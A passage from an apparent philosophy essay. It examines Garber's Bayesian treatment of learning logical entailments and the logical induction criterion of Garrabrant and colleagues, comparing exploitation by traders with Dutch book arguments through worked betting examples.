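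T3 covers all values of P(h) and P(h entails e) strictly between 0 and 1, apart from a few cases that propositional logic already settles. For each such pair of values, infinitely many coherent sets of credences have those values, satisfy (K*), give e probability 1, and make P(h | h entails e) greater than P(h).

Garber gives an example in which P(h) = 0.4, P(h entails e) = 0.4 and P(e) = 1. Since e is certain, the four worlds in which it is false have probability 0. The other four have these probabilities:

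| | h is true | h is false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "h entails e" is true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| "h entails e" is false | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

When the scientist learns that h entails e, she discards the second row, and her credence in h rises from 0.4 to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. Her credence in e was 1 throughout, so the increase comes entirely from learning a logical fact. Her credences were coherent, in the local sense, both before and after.

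### How little (K*) requires

The same totals also allow the opposite result. If the table's top left cell holds 0.02 instead of 0.3, and the other three hold 0.38, 0.38 and 0.22, then P(h) and P(h entails e) are still 0.4, e is still certain, and (K*) still holds, but learning that h entails e lowers the scientist's credence in h from 0.4 to 0.05. Garber remarks in a note that his method of construction also yields cases like this. With these totals, the top left cell can hold anything from 0 to 0.4, so her new credence in h can be anything from 0 to 1.

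This looks very like the indeterminacy that Garber complained of in evolving probability. He can reply that on his model the scientist's earlier credences settle how she must respond to the proof, so she cannot wait for it and then decide. That is a real advantage, but his model hardly limits those earlier credences, so it gives no more reason than evolving probability did to expect that Einstein's discovery should have encouraged him.

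Garber says that discovering that h entails e raises the reasoner's credence in h if and only if she thinks the entailment is more likely if h is true than if h is false. In his table, those probabilities are 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 and 0.1 / 0.6 ≈ 0.17. He admits that he could not find an illuminating description of the circumstances in which it is always reasonable to expect this difference.

Glymour heard Garber's proposal before publishing his own book, and replied to it there. He agreed that finding a connection between theory and evidence is what matters, but he thought degrees of belief were at best a by-product, because scientists who favour different theories can agree on which evidence is relevant. Garber answers that connections are too easy to find. On Glymour's account, a hypothesis gains support when the evidence, together with some auxiliary theory, yields a positive instance of it.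 With a sufficiently contrived auxiliary theory, figures from a sociological survey can yield a positive instance of an equation in physics. Garber thinks prior credences can separate the contrived connections from the serious ones. Perhaps they can, but only if the credences are sensible, and Garber's theory does not require them to be.

The credence in the entailment is just as free. Even if e follows from h in one line, the scientist may give "h entails e" a credence of 0.01 and remain coherent. Nor does (K*) ensure that the word "entails" means entailment. As Garber points out, the condition would still hold if "A entails B" meant only "A and B". (K*) also allows a person to be certain that A entails B and that B entails C, yet think it unlikely that A entails C. Garber lists several principles that could be added to rule this out, but he warns that each leaves less freedom and brings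 the theory closer to logical omniscience. He gives no principle for deciding when to stop adding them, so his coherence condition, like Hacking's, cannot fault Boris for his confidence in a 9.

### Too much logic and too little

Eells argues that local Bayesianism requires too much in one respect and too little in another. It requires certainty of every tautology of L*, including some too long for anyone to check. Yet it lets a person give any credence to "everything that is F is F", which counts as atomic in L* because its truth depends on the word "everything". A local language with words for "all" and "some" would handle this example, but the same problem would arise with the next kind of logic, because the language would still contain unmanageable truths and leave out trivial ones. Eells credits the point to Martin Barrett, a member of his seminar.

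Howson also has a sharper version. Suppose that A and B are long sentences built up within L, and that A implies B by truth tables alone. A coherent person must then be certain of "if A then B". Suppose also that a theory h and some evidence e, spelled out in full, have exactly the same structure as A and B, but that she has entered them in her calculator as single units. She may then be unsure whether h entails e. So the theory requires her to be certain in one case but not in the other, although the logic is equally hard in both. Howson calls this "selective blindness".

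Garber had anticipated part of this. He distinguishes being certain that "if A then B" is true from being certain that it is valid, or true by logic alone. Only the latter amounts to certainty that A entails B. A person can have one certainty without the other, so there is no formal contradiction. But it is hard to see how she could have become certain that a very long sentence is true except by seeing that it is valid. Eells remarks that we can hardly suppose a reliable informant has told her about each such sentence. Garber offers to add a rule that anyone must be certain of "A entails B" whenever "if A then B" is a tautology of L. He sees no particular need for the rule but thinks it would do little harm, because the entailments that interest scientists usually depend on more than truth tables.

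The charge of requiring too much also loses some of its force if we take the calculator comparison seriously. With three atomic sentences, a person has only eight worlds to survey, which is manageable. The demand becomes absurd only for the infinite language L*, which Garber introduces to prove a general result. He expects working scientists to use much smaller languages. The charge of requiring too little is harder to answer. The user decides which sentences to enter as single units, and if she enters an obvious entailment that way, the theory lets her doubt it. Garber's norm does not apply to any of the logic she does in choosing and interpreting her sentences, because she does it outside the calculator.

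### Attempts at repair

Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, tries to supply what Garber could not, a general condition under which learning of an entailment should raise a person's confidence. His example is Newton's explanation of the tides. Jeffrey supposes that Newton expected his theory to imply the truth about the tides before he knew the detailed facts. Let S be "h implies something about the tides" and T be "h implies the truth about the tides". Jeffrey, with help from John Etchemendy, David Lewis and Calvin Normore, proves that learning T raises a person's credence in h under two conditions:

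1. She is not already certain that h implies nothing false about the tides, so P(S) is greater than P(T).
2. Learning S by itself would not lower her credence in h, so P(h & S) is at least P(h) × P(S).

The proof begins with (K*), which gives P(h & T) = P(h & S) because a true theory cannot imply anything false. By condition 2 this is at least P(h) × P(S), which by condition 1 is greater than P(h) × P(T). Dividing by P(T) gives P(h | T) > P(h). For example, if P(h) is 0.4, P(S) is 0.5, P(T) is 0.4, and learning S would not change the probability of h, then P(h & T) = 0.2 and learning T raises the probability of h from 0.4 to 0.5.

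Condition 2 excludes cases where an implication should alarm us. Jeffrey thinks we should trust a theory of acupuncture less if it turns out to imply the correct value for the gravitational red shift, an effect of gravity on light. Such a theory probably implies everything and is therefore inconsistent.

Eells replies that condition 2 also excludes cases in which the discovery should count in favour of h. Suppose a scientist is certain of e, has credence 0.6 in h on other grounds, and has no idea whether h entails e or "not e", so she gives each a credence of 0.1. If h entails "not e", then h is false. Learning only that h entails one or the other would therefore leave her credence in h at 0.5 or less, and condition 2 fails. Yet if her credence that h is true and entails e is 0.08, learning that h entails e will raise her credence in h from 0.6 to 0.8, and the result is more impressive because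 she thought it unlikely. Eells concludes that no single formula will identify every case in which learning of an entailment should support a theory. Whether it should depends on what the theory and the evidence are about and on what else the person believes, as it does with ordinary evidence.

Later repairs change what the scientist learns. Hartmann and Fitelson (2015), in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, replace "h entails e" with the claim that h is a satisfactory explanation of e, and add a similar claim about h's nearest competitor. They derive from four conditions on these claims that learning the claim about h raises her credence in h, without needing to assume that P(e) = 1. Sprenger (2014), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, also has her learn that h accounts for e, but measures the effect by the credences she would have had if she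 did not already know e.

Pregel (2023), in *Reply to Sprenger's "A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence"*, objects that the historical problem was to explain why someone who did know e became more confident. That seems right, since Einstein already knew how Mercury moved when his confidence rose. Kinney (2019), in *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, accepts Garber's solution for the sake of argument, but calls the two newer ones "either unsound or under-motivated". Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, report that no solution has won general acceptance. They suggest another, in which a hypothesis gains support when we become more confident that it is the only way to account for what we already know.

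Howson would abandon the whole approach. Logicians can use a method due to Kurt Gödel to translate a claim that one sentence entails another into a claim about whole numbers. Garber's theory therefore implies that a truth of arithmetic confirmed general relativity, which Howson finds "bizarre". Einstein and nearly all physicists since have said that the motion of Mercury itself confirmed it. Howson accepts that discovering the entailment raised Einstein's confidence, but adds that a drug might have done the same, and we would not call the drug evidence. He prefers an older, objective form of Bayesianism, which compares how probable Mercury's motion is on general relativity with how probable it is on the rival theory. The motion is very probable on general relativity and extremely improbable on the rival, so it strongly confirms Einstein's theory, provided we do not set the motion's probability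 to 1 merely because we know about it.

This agrees better with what physicists say about Mercury. But it is not bizarre for arithmetic to change our confidence in something else. An engineer who finds a mistake in the calculations for a bridge has good reason to trust the bridge less. Howson's proposal explains how theory and evidence are related once someone has found the entailment. He describes it as the reasoning of an ideal robot "when informed that GR entails M", where GR is general relativity and M is Mercury's motion. A robot that needs this information was previously unsure of a logical truth, and his theory does not specify how confident it should have been.

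The repairs to Garber's theory do not help to set a credence in "h entails e" either, because they concern how much a scientist's credence in h should rise once she discovers the entailment. The scientist in his example simply chose her credence of 0.4 in "h entails e", and neither his theorems nor Jeffrey's would have prevented her from choosing 0.04. A mathematician who has spent a month trying to derive e from h gets no guidance from them on how likely it is that a derivation exists.

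## How exploitation differs from a Dutch book

Garrabrant and colleagues describe the logical induction criterion as a weakening of the rule against Dutch books, but the two differ in more than the limit on the bettor's computing power. If that were the only difference, anyone who satisfied the rule against Dutch books would also satisfy the criterion, yet a reasoner with perfectly coherent credences can fail it. A reasoner can also meet the criterion while being incoherent every day.

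### What the bettor has to achieve

In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani (2015) describes Alan, whose credence is 0.6 that all whales are mammals and 0.5 that not all whales are mammals. Tickets paying £1 on each claim cost him £1.10 in total, and exactly one pays out, so he loses 10p. To explain what makes the loss guaranteed, Mahtani imagines a bookmaker who reads Alan's sentences and credences in a spreadsheet but understands only the logical words, such as "all" and "not". On this test, Alan is incoherent because the two bets together lose money whatever the other words mean. Pust, in *Dutch Books and Logical Form*, thinks this test is too lenient. Someone who doubts that nothing is red and green all over seems as incoherent as Alan, but passes the test because that sentence is not a truth of standard logic.

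A trader, the rule that bets against the reasoner in logical induction, can also profit without information about what the sentences mean. If a sentence and its double negation have different prices, the trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. Other facts come from the deductive process, which adds newly proved sentences each day. A world is plausible on a given day if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything proved so far true. Pust's sentence about red and green would restrict which worlds are plausible once the process had asserted it.

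A possible loss can thus become certain as more is proved. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a trader buys ten $1 tickets on one sentence at 20 cents each and ten on another at 30 cents each, for $5 in all. Later the deductive process proves that at least one of the two sentences is true. The tickets are then worth at least $10 in every plausible world, so the trader is at least $5 ahead, even if neither sentence is ever proved. Under Hacking's contract, which pays only when people find out the answer, the trader might never collect.

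*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats a Dutch book as a yes-or-no test because a bookmaker can enlarge any sure loss by raising the stakes. Measuring how incoherent a person is requires limiting the stakes or adjusting for them.

If each of Alan's bets is capped at one £1 ticket, his greatest sure loss is 10p, which matches the total of 0.10 by which his two credences must change to become coherent. If the cap is £1 for both bets together, his greatest sure loss is 5p, which matches the 0.05 by which each credence must change if he adjusts both equally. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) credits a general version of the first result to De Bona and Finger, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) states a general version of the second.

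*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) considers bets spread over time, with losses limited by the bettor's wealth. Let D be the largest difference, over all events, between the probability a forecaster now gives an event and the probability it expects to give it after updating. The greatest sure loss is D / (1 + D) of the initial wealth, which is a fifth when D is 0.25.

All these measures limit the stakes but still require that the reasoner be guaranteed to lose, which exploitation does not. A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's net worth, taken over all days and all the worlds plausible on those days, is bounded below but not above. The trader need not profit in every world, or in the actual one. The criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader exploit the reasoner. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of credences that meets this requirement, and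 Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can produce one for any deductive process.

### Coherent credences that fail

Suppose we add infinitely many new sentences, called tosses, to the language of arithmetic, and they appear in no axiom. Any combination of true and false tosses is then consistent with the axioms. A reasoner treats them like tosses of a fair coin, with credence 1/2 in each and 2^−k in "the first k are all true", and never changes these credences. These credences are coherent, so nobody can make a Dutch book against the reasoner, and its incoherence is zero on the measures just described.

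Now let a trader buy one $1 share of "the first k are all true" on each day k, at the price of 2^−k. The shares cost 50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on, so the total never reaches $1. Here is the trader's position after ten days:

| True tosses before the first false one | Value of the shares | Net worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | −$0.999 |
| 1 | $1 | $0.001 |
| 5 | $5 | $4.001 |
| 10 or more | $10 | $9.001 |

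After n days, the shares are worth n dollars in the world where every toss sentence is true. The deductive process never rules that world out, so the trader's net worth has no upper bound. Since the trader can never lose more than $1, it exploits the reasoner.

The bets are fair by the reasoner's own credences, which give the trader a one in two chance of losing its money and only a one in 2,048 chance of ever being more than $10 ahead. The reasoner's mistake, if it has made one, is letting its credence in a very easily described world shrink to zero without any evidence against that world.

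A reasoner who more readily expects a pattern can still be exploited. Under Laplace's rule of succession, after k tosses that all came out true, the next is true with probability (k + 1)/(k + 2), which is about 99.9 per cent after a thousand tosses. But the probability that the first k tosses are all true is 1/(k + 1), which still shrinks to zero as k grows. On days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, a trader can buy one share in "the first k tosses are all true", where k is the day number, at prices of 1/2, 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and so on. All the shares together cost less than $1.27, and in the world where every toss is true, their total value grows without limit.

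To withstand such traders, a reasoner must keep its credence that the first k sentences are all true above some fixed positive number, however large k becomes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's credences converge, and that their limits meet this condition for any consistent list of sentences that a computer can enumerate. Their example is standard set theory, which has infinitely many axioms. A reasoner who treated the axioms as independent coin tosses would be coherent, but would give zero credence to their all being true.

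The inductor's limiting credence in a sentence that the axioms do not refute is at least C × 2^−κ, where κ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence. This lower bound is higher for simpler sentences. But the theorem establishes only that C is positive for each inductor, so it does not determine how open to simple patterns a reasoner should be.

A rule that was simply weaker than the one against Dutch books would forbid only unlimited profit in every plausible world. The coin-toss reasoner would satisfy it, and many of the main theorems about logical inductors would still hold. These include the theorems that credences converge, that an inductor learns to trust theorems before they are proved, and that it gives about 10 per cent to each value of an unpredictable digit of pi, since the trader's profit in each proof grows in every plausible world. But the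 requirement of openness to undecided sentences would no longer follow, because its proof uses a trader that may never profit in the actual world.

### A reasoner with nothing left to learn

A logical inductor's credences converge to limits that are coherent, give every theorem credence 1, and have the openness that the coin-toss reasoner lacks. A reasoner that held these limiting credences every day would be logically omniscient but would still fail the criterion.

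To see why, take the tosses again. There are 2^m possible descriptions of the first m tosses, exactly one of which is right. The reasoner's credences in them add up to 1, so at least one credence is no greater than 2^−m. A trader goes through the descriptions one a day, for m = 1, then m = 2, and so on. Each day it sells yesterday's shares and buys 2^m shares of today's description, or as many as $1 will buy if that is fewer. Because prices never change, it always gets back what it paid and never has more than $1 at risk. When it reaches a description priced at 2^−m or less, it gets 2^m shares for at most $1. For m = 20, these are worth over a million dollars in any world where the description is true. Since m keeps growing, the trader's net worth has no upper bound.

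The argument needs only coherence and constancy, so every coherent reasoner whose credences never change fails in the same way if its language contains such sentences. The definition of a logical inductor already excludes the omniscient reasoner by requiring computability, but the definition of exploitation applies to any sequence of credences. A logical inductor can escape this trader by changing its prices so that the trader keeps selling for less than it paid and its losses grow without limit.

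Some students of the criterion have taken the result as evidence that the criterion is too strong. The trader never banks a profit. Its paper gains are unlimited in only one world, found by always following the cheaper continuation, and even there it is behind on most days. No program can generate that world, because if one could, the reasoner's credences along it would have stayed above a positive minimum. We could weaken the criterion by ignoring gains confined to a set of worlds with probability zero on some suitable measure, or by requiring the trader's net worth to grow towards infinity instead of merely reaching higher and higher peaks. The second change probably wouldn't protect the constant reasoner from exploitation. A proof sketch suggests that a more patient trader could choose its sentences one at a time, so that the first n together cost at most 2^−n, and keep its shares.

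Defenders of the criterion reply that weakening it would make little practical difference. They report an unpublished result that any method satisfying a certain relaxed version for every deductive process also satisfies the original for every deductive process. The relaxed version allows constant credences only when someone has chosen them to suit a particular deductive process, which requires knowing in advance what it will prove. If the result holds, it is a good defence of the criterion as a standard for reasoners who still have logic to learn. But an omniscient reasoner can fail the criterion, and it is hard to say what is wrong with such a reasoner, so failing may not always be a fault.

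### What a single day's credences may be

Coherence is not enough to meet the criterion, and it is not required on any particular day either. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a theorem they call closure under finite perturbations, which says that if two sequences of credences differ on only finitely many days, either both meet the criterion or neither does. We could take a logical inductor and set all its credences on day 23 to 0, including its credence in 1 + 1 = 2, and it would still be a logical inductor.

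The proof converts any trader that exploits one sequence into a trader that exploits the other. The new trader has the first sequence's prices for the altered days written into its program, and after those days it places the same orders as the old one. The two traders' net worths therefore differ only by what they made or lost on the altered days, which is a bounded amount. Since the old trader's net worth is bounded below and unbounded above, the new trader's is too.

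A mistake in one day's prices is enough for a Dutch book of any size, but exploitation requires a single trader to make unlimited gains. On day 23, a ticket paying $1 if it rained and a ticket paying $1 if it didn't were both free, so anyone who took one of each was certain to collect $1, and a million pairs would bring in $1 million. There was no limit to how much a trader could make that day, but any given trader places an order of a fixed size and so makes a fixed amount.

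The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct is incoherent every day, because it gives non-zero credence to only finitely many sentences at a time. For infinitely many sentences, it has credence 0 in both the sentence and its negation. Mahtani's bookmaker could find such a pair in the spreadsheet and make a guaranteed profit. A trader, by contrast, has to choose its sentences before seeing the prices, and can name only finitely many. The size of its orders can depend on the prices, but only continuously. The algorithm simulates a market of traders, which one more trader joins each day, and it examines their rules before setting the day's prices, so it can price the sentences they name accordingly.

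This tolerance does not extend to a mistake that a trader can find every day, even if the mistake shrinks rapidly. Suppose that on each day n a reasoner's credences in "it will rain" and "it will not rain" add up to 1 + 2^−n. Someone who sold one pair of tickets each day would never make more than $1 in total. But a trader can sell 2^n pairs on day n for 2^n + 1 dollars and pay out exactly 2^n dollars, making $1 a day without risk. The trader therefore exploits the reasoner.

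### Deadlines

Garber complained that if coherence is only a goal, almost any credences are acceptable in the meantime. Closure under finite perturbations strengthens his complaint, because it implies that no finite sequence of credences violates the criterion. Dora could give credence 0.9 to each of the ten possible values of a digit for the rest of her life, and some logical inductor would begin with exactly her credences.

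The criterion requires more than coherence in the limit. Suppose a program takes longer to run on larger inputs. For each input n, a reasoner is certain that the output will be 0 and also certain that it will be 1, and it corrects itself only when the program finishes. Its credence about each output ends up correct. But until then, a trader can sell it a pair of tickets for $2, one on each answer. Each ticket pays $1 if its answer is right, so at most one of them will pay. The trader can repeat this forever without risking more than a fixed sum if it limits the number of unsettled bets.

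A logical inductor must learn such patterns in what Garrabrant and colleagues call "a timely manner". Given a list of theorems that a computer can write out efficiently, its credence in the nth theorem on day n must approach 1 as n grows. Suppose the first theorem takes 1 day to prove, and each later one takes ten times as long as the one before. Proving the tenth takes a billion days, or about 2.7 million years, but the deadline for being confident of it is day 10. The inductor can miss some deadlines, but for any fixed margin, its credence can fall short of 1 by more than that margin on only finitely many of them. The same requirement applies to a list of every second theorem, so the inductor must eventually learn two theorems a day, and by similar reasoning three a day or more.

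This answers Garber's complaint as far as it concerns reasoners who put off coherence until they have a proof. It does not give us a standard for today's credences, because the criterion sets no limit on how many early deadlines a reasoner may miss. We could not add a computable timetable either. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable rule can specify, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which an inductor's credence in the theorem will stay within that margin of 1. With such a rule, we could test whether any sentence was provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the inductor's credence was too low after the deadline for some margin. The test would always finish, because an inductor's credence in an unprovable sentence settles below 1. But no computer can carry out this test for every sentence of arithmetic. The proof depends on the inductor not becoming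 certain of undecided sentences, even in the limit, so this is part of the reason there is no timetable.

The criterion is therefore a norm for methods of forming credences over time. We can sometimes prove today that a method will fail it, as with the coin-toss reasoner's method. Boris's method may also fail if he gives credence 0.91 to a 9 for every digit of pi that he cannot compute in time. Suppose that about one such digit in ten is a 9. A trader who sells him a ticket on each digit that pays $1 if the digit is a 9, while limiting the number of unsettled bets, receives $91 for every hundred tickets and pays out about $10. But if Boris has a sound method and departs from it only for the 10^100th digit, his credence of 0.91 does not violate the criterion. To apply the criterion to a person, we would first have to decide what method he is following, and we can seldom infer that from one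 credence.

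## Is exploitability a practical fault?

Someone whose method of forming credences is exploitable seems to risk losing money, which looks like a good reason to change the method. Garrabrant and colleagues introduce their definition of exploitation with such a case. A reasoner gives "1 + 1 = 2" a credence of 0.5 every day, even after the deductive process has proved it, and a trader buys one $1 share in the sentence each day for 50 cents. The example assumes that the reasoner must trade at its own prices and pay $1 on every share once the proof appears. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader never has more than $5 at risk, and it makes 50 cents on every share it buys.

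The practical argument that this case suggests has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A credence of p in a sentence commits a reasoner to buying or selling $1 shares in it for p dollars each.
2. If a reasoner's credences are exploitable, some efficiently computable trader could make trades of this kind with no limit on its gains and a fixed limit on its losses.
3. The reasoner loses what the trader gains, and it is bad for a reasoner to be open to unlimited losses.
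4. Therefore a reasoner should not have exploitable credences.

Premise 2 does little more than restate the definition, provided "gains" means gains in some plausible world. The difficult steps are from credences to trades and from a trader's gains to anything bad for the reasoner.

### From credences to trades

Garrabrant and colleagues stipulate that the reasoner in their example has to trade. They describe the picture as "illustrative but incomplete", and they do not claim that real reasoners are in this position, though a few are. A firm that ran an automated market in mathematical conjectures would have to post prices and trade with anyone, and the argument would be good commercial advice for it. But a mathematician with opinions about conjectures can decline to bet.

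Someone who is willing to bet may still have good reasons not to treat her credence as a price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. He might accept either of two $2 bets but not both, because he doesn't want to risk walking home. Similarly, a trader in a market of sentences may build up thousands of positions that the reasoner would accept individually, but the reasoner's credences do not determine whether it would accept them all together.

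The delay before a bet pays out is a more serious problem. The buyer pays the seller now and has to wait for any winnings. This hardly matters for a horse race, but suppose a reasoner is certain that somebody will prove a theorem in exactly a hundred years. At an interest rate of 2 per cent a year, a share that pays $1 when the theorem is proved is worth about 14 cents today, so it would be foolish to pay 99 cents for it. A logical inductor has to become nearly certain of some theorems long before the deductive process proves them, and its prices for them must then be close to $1. So the premise about commitment is least plausible for the credences that distinguish a logical inductor from someone who waits for proofs. We could stipulate that shares earn interest, or that the reasoner doesn't mind waiting, but then we would no longer be describing a loss that real reasoners face.

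### Who loses, and how much

The criterion does not require any trader to exist, and a reasoner who expects never to meet one has little reason to guard against it. It is also not obvious which traders to guard against. Garrabrant and colleagues count a strategy as efficient if the time needed to generate the orders for day *n* is at most polynomial in *n*. They chose this limit because it is mathematically convenient, and they note that a stricter one would give "dumber" inductors that run faster. A shorter account of the theory, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), also treats the choice of polynomial time as inessential to the definition. This is reasonable in a mathematical definition, but someone who wanted to protect her money would set the limit according to the opponents she was likely to meet.

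An exploitable reasoner might also meet a generous opponent. If one trader can make unlimited gains at her prices, another who places the opposite orders will lose unlimited amounts to her. The philosopher Alan Hájek raised this problem for ordinary Dutch books and called the profitable version a "Czech book". His solution is to assume that agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. Even a coherent person can then be sure of winning, for instance if somebody offers her a $1 ticket on a known truth for 80 cents, but only an incoherent person can be sure of losing. The same solution works for exploitation. A logical inductor would make unlimited gains from someone who paid $1.10 every day for a share in "1 + 1 = 2". Reasoners who aren't exploitable can therefore make unlimited gains too, but only exploitable ones can make unlimited losses to a trader whose own risk is limited.

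The fact that no real agent trades for ever does more damage. Consider two reasoners who each trade for a million days with someone who buys at most one share a day in "1 + 1 = 2", which the deductive process proved at the start:

| Reasoner | Price of the share | Loss after a million days | Meets the criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow learner | 50 cents for a million days, then the prices of a logical inductor | $500,000 | Yes |
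| Occasional slip | 99 cents on days 1, 10, 100 and so on, otherwise $1 | 7 cents | No |

The slow learner's prices differ from a logical inductor's on only finitely many days, so it is a logical inductor too. The other reasoner makes a tiny mistake infinitely often, so a trader who waits for the right days exploits it. Anyone who cares about money and expects to live for less than a million days should prefer to be the second reasoner. Even for an agent that lives for ever, losses that add up without limit can do limited harm. At 2 per cent annual interest, losing 50 cents a day for ever is equivalent to losing about $9,000 now.

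In some cases an exploitable reasoner loses nothing. The trader who exploits the coin-toss reasoner gains without limit only in the world where every toss is true, and if the first toss is false, the reasoner is nearly a dollar better off. Even when the trader gains in every plausible world, a reasoner that pays only on proved sentences may never have to pay, because the trader may hold shares in sentences that nobody can prove.

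### What a loss is worth

The criterion measures everything in shares that pay $1 and does not take into account what the reasoner wants, so some of what it prohibits could be worth accepting. A small certain loss may be better than a chance of a large one, and a reasoner might accept losing money to a trader whose company it enjoys.

Reducing exploitability can also cost more than it saves. Suppose that a reasoner is losing $1 a day to a trader, and could stop this by adopting a better method that costs $2 a day to run. On practical grounds, it should keep its current method. Hacking's bettor could compare the resources a calculation takes with its expected benefit, but the criterion specifies neither. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory of logical inductors gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for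 various tasks, so we can't say how much it would need to become less exploitable by a certain date.

An older tradition does take into account the time and effort that deliberation requires. In 1971 Good distinguished "type I" rationality, which is perfect, from "type II" rationality, which allows for this time and effort, and he considered applying the latter to chess programs. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) propose a related standard, by which the best program is the one that would do best in its environment out of all those a given machine can run. A program that computes for too long before acting will do badly by this standard, however good its credences are, and an exploitable program could be the best one available.

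### Losing without a bookmaker

One good reply from defenders of the practical argument is that it concerns policies, not particular losses. When we choose a method for forming credences, we don't know whom we will deal with or for how long, so we have reason to want a guarantee that covers every efficient opponent. Cipher designers reason this way when they assume an attacker with great computing power, without knowing who will attack. The comparison is fair, but people who buy ciphers also consider how likely an attack is and what the protection costs. And a good cipher protects a message sent today, whereas the logical induction criterion allows any finite amount of loss.

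The other reply is that exploitable credences cost us money even when nobody is betting against us. I think examples support this reply better than they support the first.

Ramsey remarked that whoever goes to the station is betting that a train will run. Suppose Boris looks after a program that runs on a new input every night. A crash costs him $1, and he can prevent it by paying 30 cents for a check. Whether the program will crash on a given input is a mathematical fact, but nobody can work it out in time. Boris's credence in a crash is 0.91 every night, although without the check the program would crash on only about one night in ten. He therefore pays 30 cents a night to avoid an average loss of about 10 cents, so he wastes about 20 cents a night even though no trader is betting against him.

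This shows that some exploitable patterns are bad for the people who have them. But whether Boris loses money depends on the price of the check. At 5 cents he would be right to buy it, and at 95 cents he would be right not to, since even his inflated credence would not justify the expense. His mistake changes what he does only when the price is between 10 and 91 cents. A trader can choose the bets that will hurt him most, but the choices he faces in ordinary life are not selected that way. The reply therefore supports only avoiding the exploitable patterns that affect our actual choices, which is much less than the criterion requires.

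### Bets as a symptom

Many defenders of the Dutch book argument hold that the bets reveal a fault the agent already has, and accept that the danger from bookmakers is not the point. Brian Skyrms, following Ramsey, regards the probability axioms as conditions for valuing a bet the same way however it is described. Brad Armendt calls the fault "divided-mind" inconsistency, which means giving one option two different values. The woman at the races values a pair of tickets, one on Ash and one on Birch, at 90 cents and a single ticket on "Ash or Birch" at 70 cents, although the pair and the single ticket pay the same whichever horse wins. She gives one option two values even if she never bets.

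This diagnosis fits a reasoner who gives a sentence and its double negation different prices, but it does not fit every failure to respect logic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who is less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem because she hasn't heard about the proof need not be valuing any option in two ways. The same is true of a reasoner who prices both "1 + 1 = 2" and its negation at 50 cents forever, whose mistake is to ignore a proof.

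Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, thinks it is a mistake to locate the fault in how people value bets. Locating it there would be right only if having a credence necessarily involved having certain betting preferences. But the probability axioms are interesting as norms only because a person's credence in one sentence can fail to produce the right credence in another. If this connection can fail, so can the connection between her credences and her preferences. Christensen also imagines agents who have beliefs but no preferences. If one of them were more confident of P than of "P or Q", something would surely be wrong with its beliefs, and it would be strained to blame the inconsistent preferences it would have if it ever developed any.

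Christensen instead proposes that a credence "sanctions" certain odds as fair. Someone with credence 2/3 may have good reasons to refuse a bet at 2 to 1, such as a dislike of risk, but other things being equal she should regard it as fair. He argues that if someone can work out a priori how to inflict a sure loss at certain odds, something is wrong with those odds, and that if a single set of beliefs sanctions all of them, something is wrong with the beliefs. He doesn't claim to have a conclusive proof, only an argument that fits our intuitions about rationality.

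The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that credences which sanction two bets separately may not sanction them together, as the man with the bus fare illustrates. Christensen later restricted the argument to "simple agents", who value only money and value every dollar equally, and concluded that if incoherent beliefs are defective in a simple agent, they are defective in everyone. The encyclopedia replies that the bets reveal a defect only in the combination of the simple agent's beliefs and preferences, so the same beliefs might be harmless in someone who wanted other things. This is a fair criticism of the claim to have removed everything practical from the argument, but it may not defeat the example of the agents without preferences, which seems persuasive without any mention of bets.

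### A defect that only a tireless trader could reveal

A trader who exploits a reasoner deals at prices from different days, unlike the bookmaker at the races, and Christensen doubts that losses spread over time show anything wrong. He imagines going out to dinner with his department, with credence 0.5 that they will go to a Thai restaurant and 0.9 that he will enjoy the meal if they do. But under his rule for revising his beliefs, he would be only 0.8 confident of enjoying the meal after learning that they are going there. A bookmaker who knows this can win $5 from him in every case by placing two bets beforehand and, if they go to the Thai restaurant, a third after Christensen has heard the news.

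A person's earlier and later beliefs need not agree, so for Christensen the loss matters only if a fault is already present before the news arrives. If it is, the bookmaker can offer the last bet in advance, conditional on their going to the Thai restaurant. Even then, Christensen thinks the bet is acceptable only to someone who endorses the rule as a reasonable way to form beliefs, and he is not confident that we fully understand this kind of endorsement.

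Exploitation does not pass this test easily. Any single day's credences are compatible with the criterion, so no set of bets at today's prices can reveal the fault. Skyrms and Armendt would look for the fault in the reasoner's commitment to a way of revising its credences. This seems right, since the program that sets its prices exists from the beginning. But we can't infer that a reasoner who endorses the program endorses all its prices at once and is therefore in conflict with itself, because thinking is supposed to change a reasoner's prices. There is nothing wrong with pricing a theorem at 50 cents today and intending to price it at 99 cents after a thousand days of thought.

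A trader's success shows that the reasoner has failed to learn. Garrabrant and colleagues argue informally that if a pattern in logic can be identified efficiently and the prices never come to reflect it, a trader can use the pattern to exploit them. On this reading, the trader stands for a pattern that the reasoner could have noticed. Its unlimited time to trade matters because it distinguishes a permanent failure from a mistake that the reasoner will eventually correct. The reading does not depend on anyone wanting money, and it covers the reasoner who ignores the proof of "1 + 1 = 2" as well as the one whose opinions conflict.

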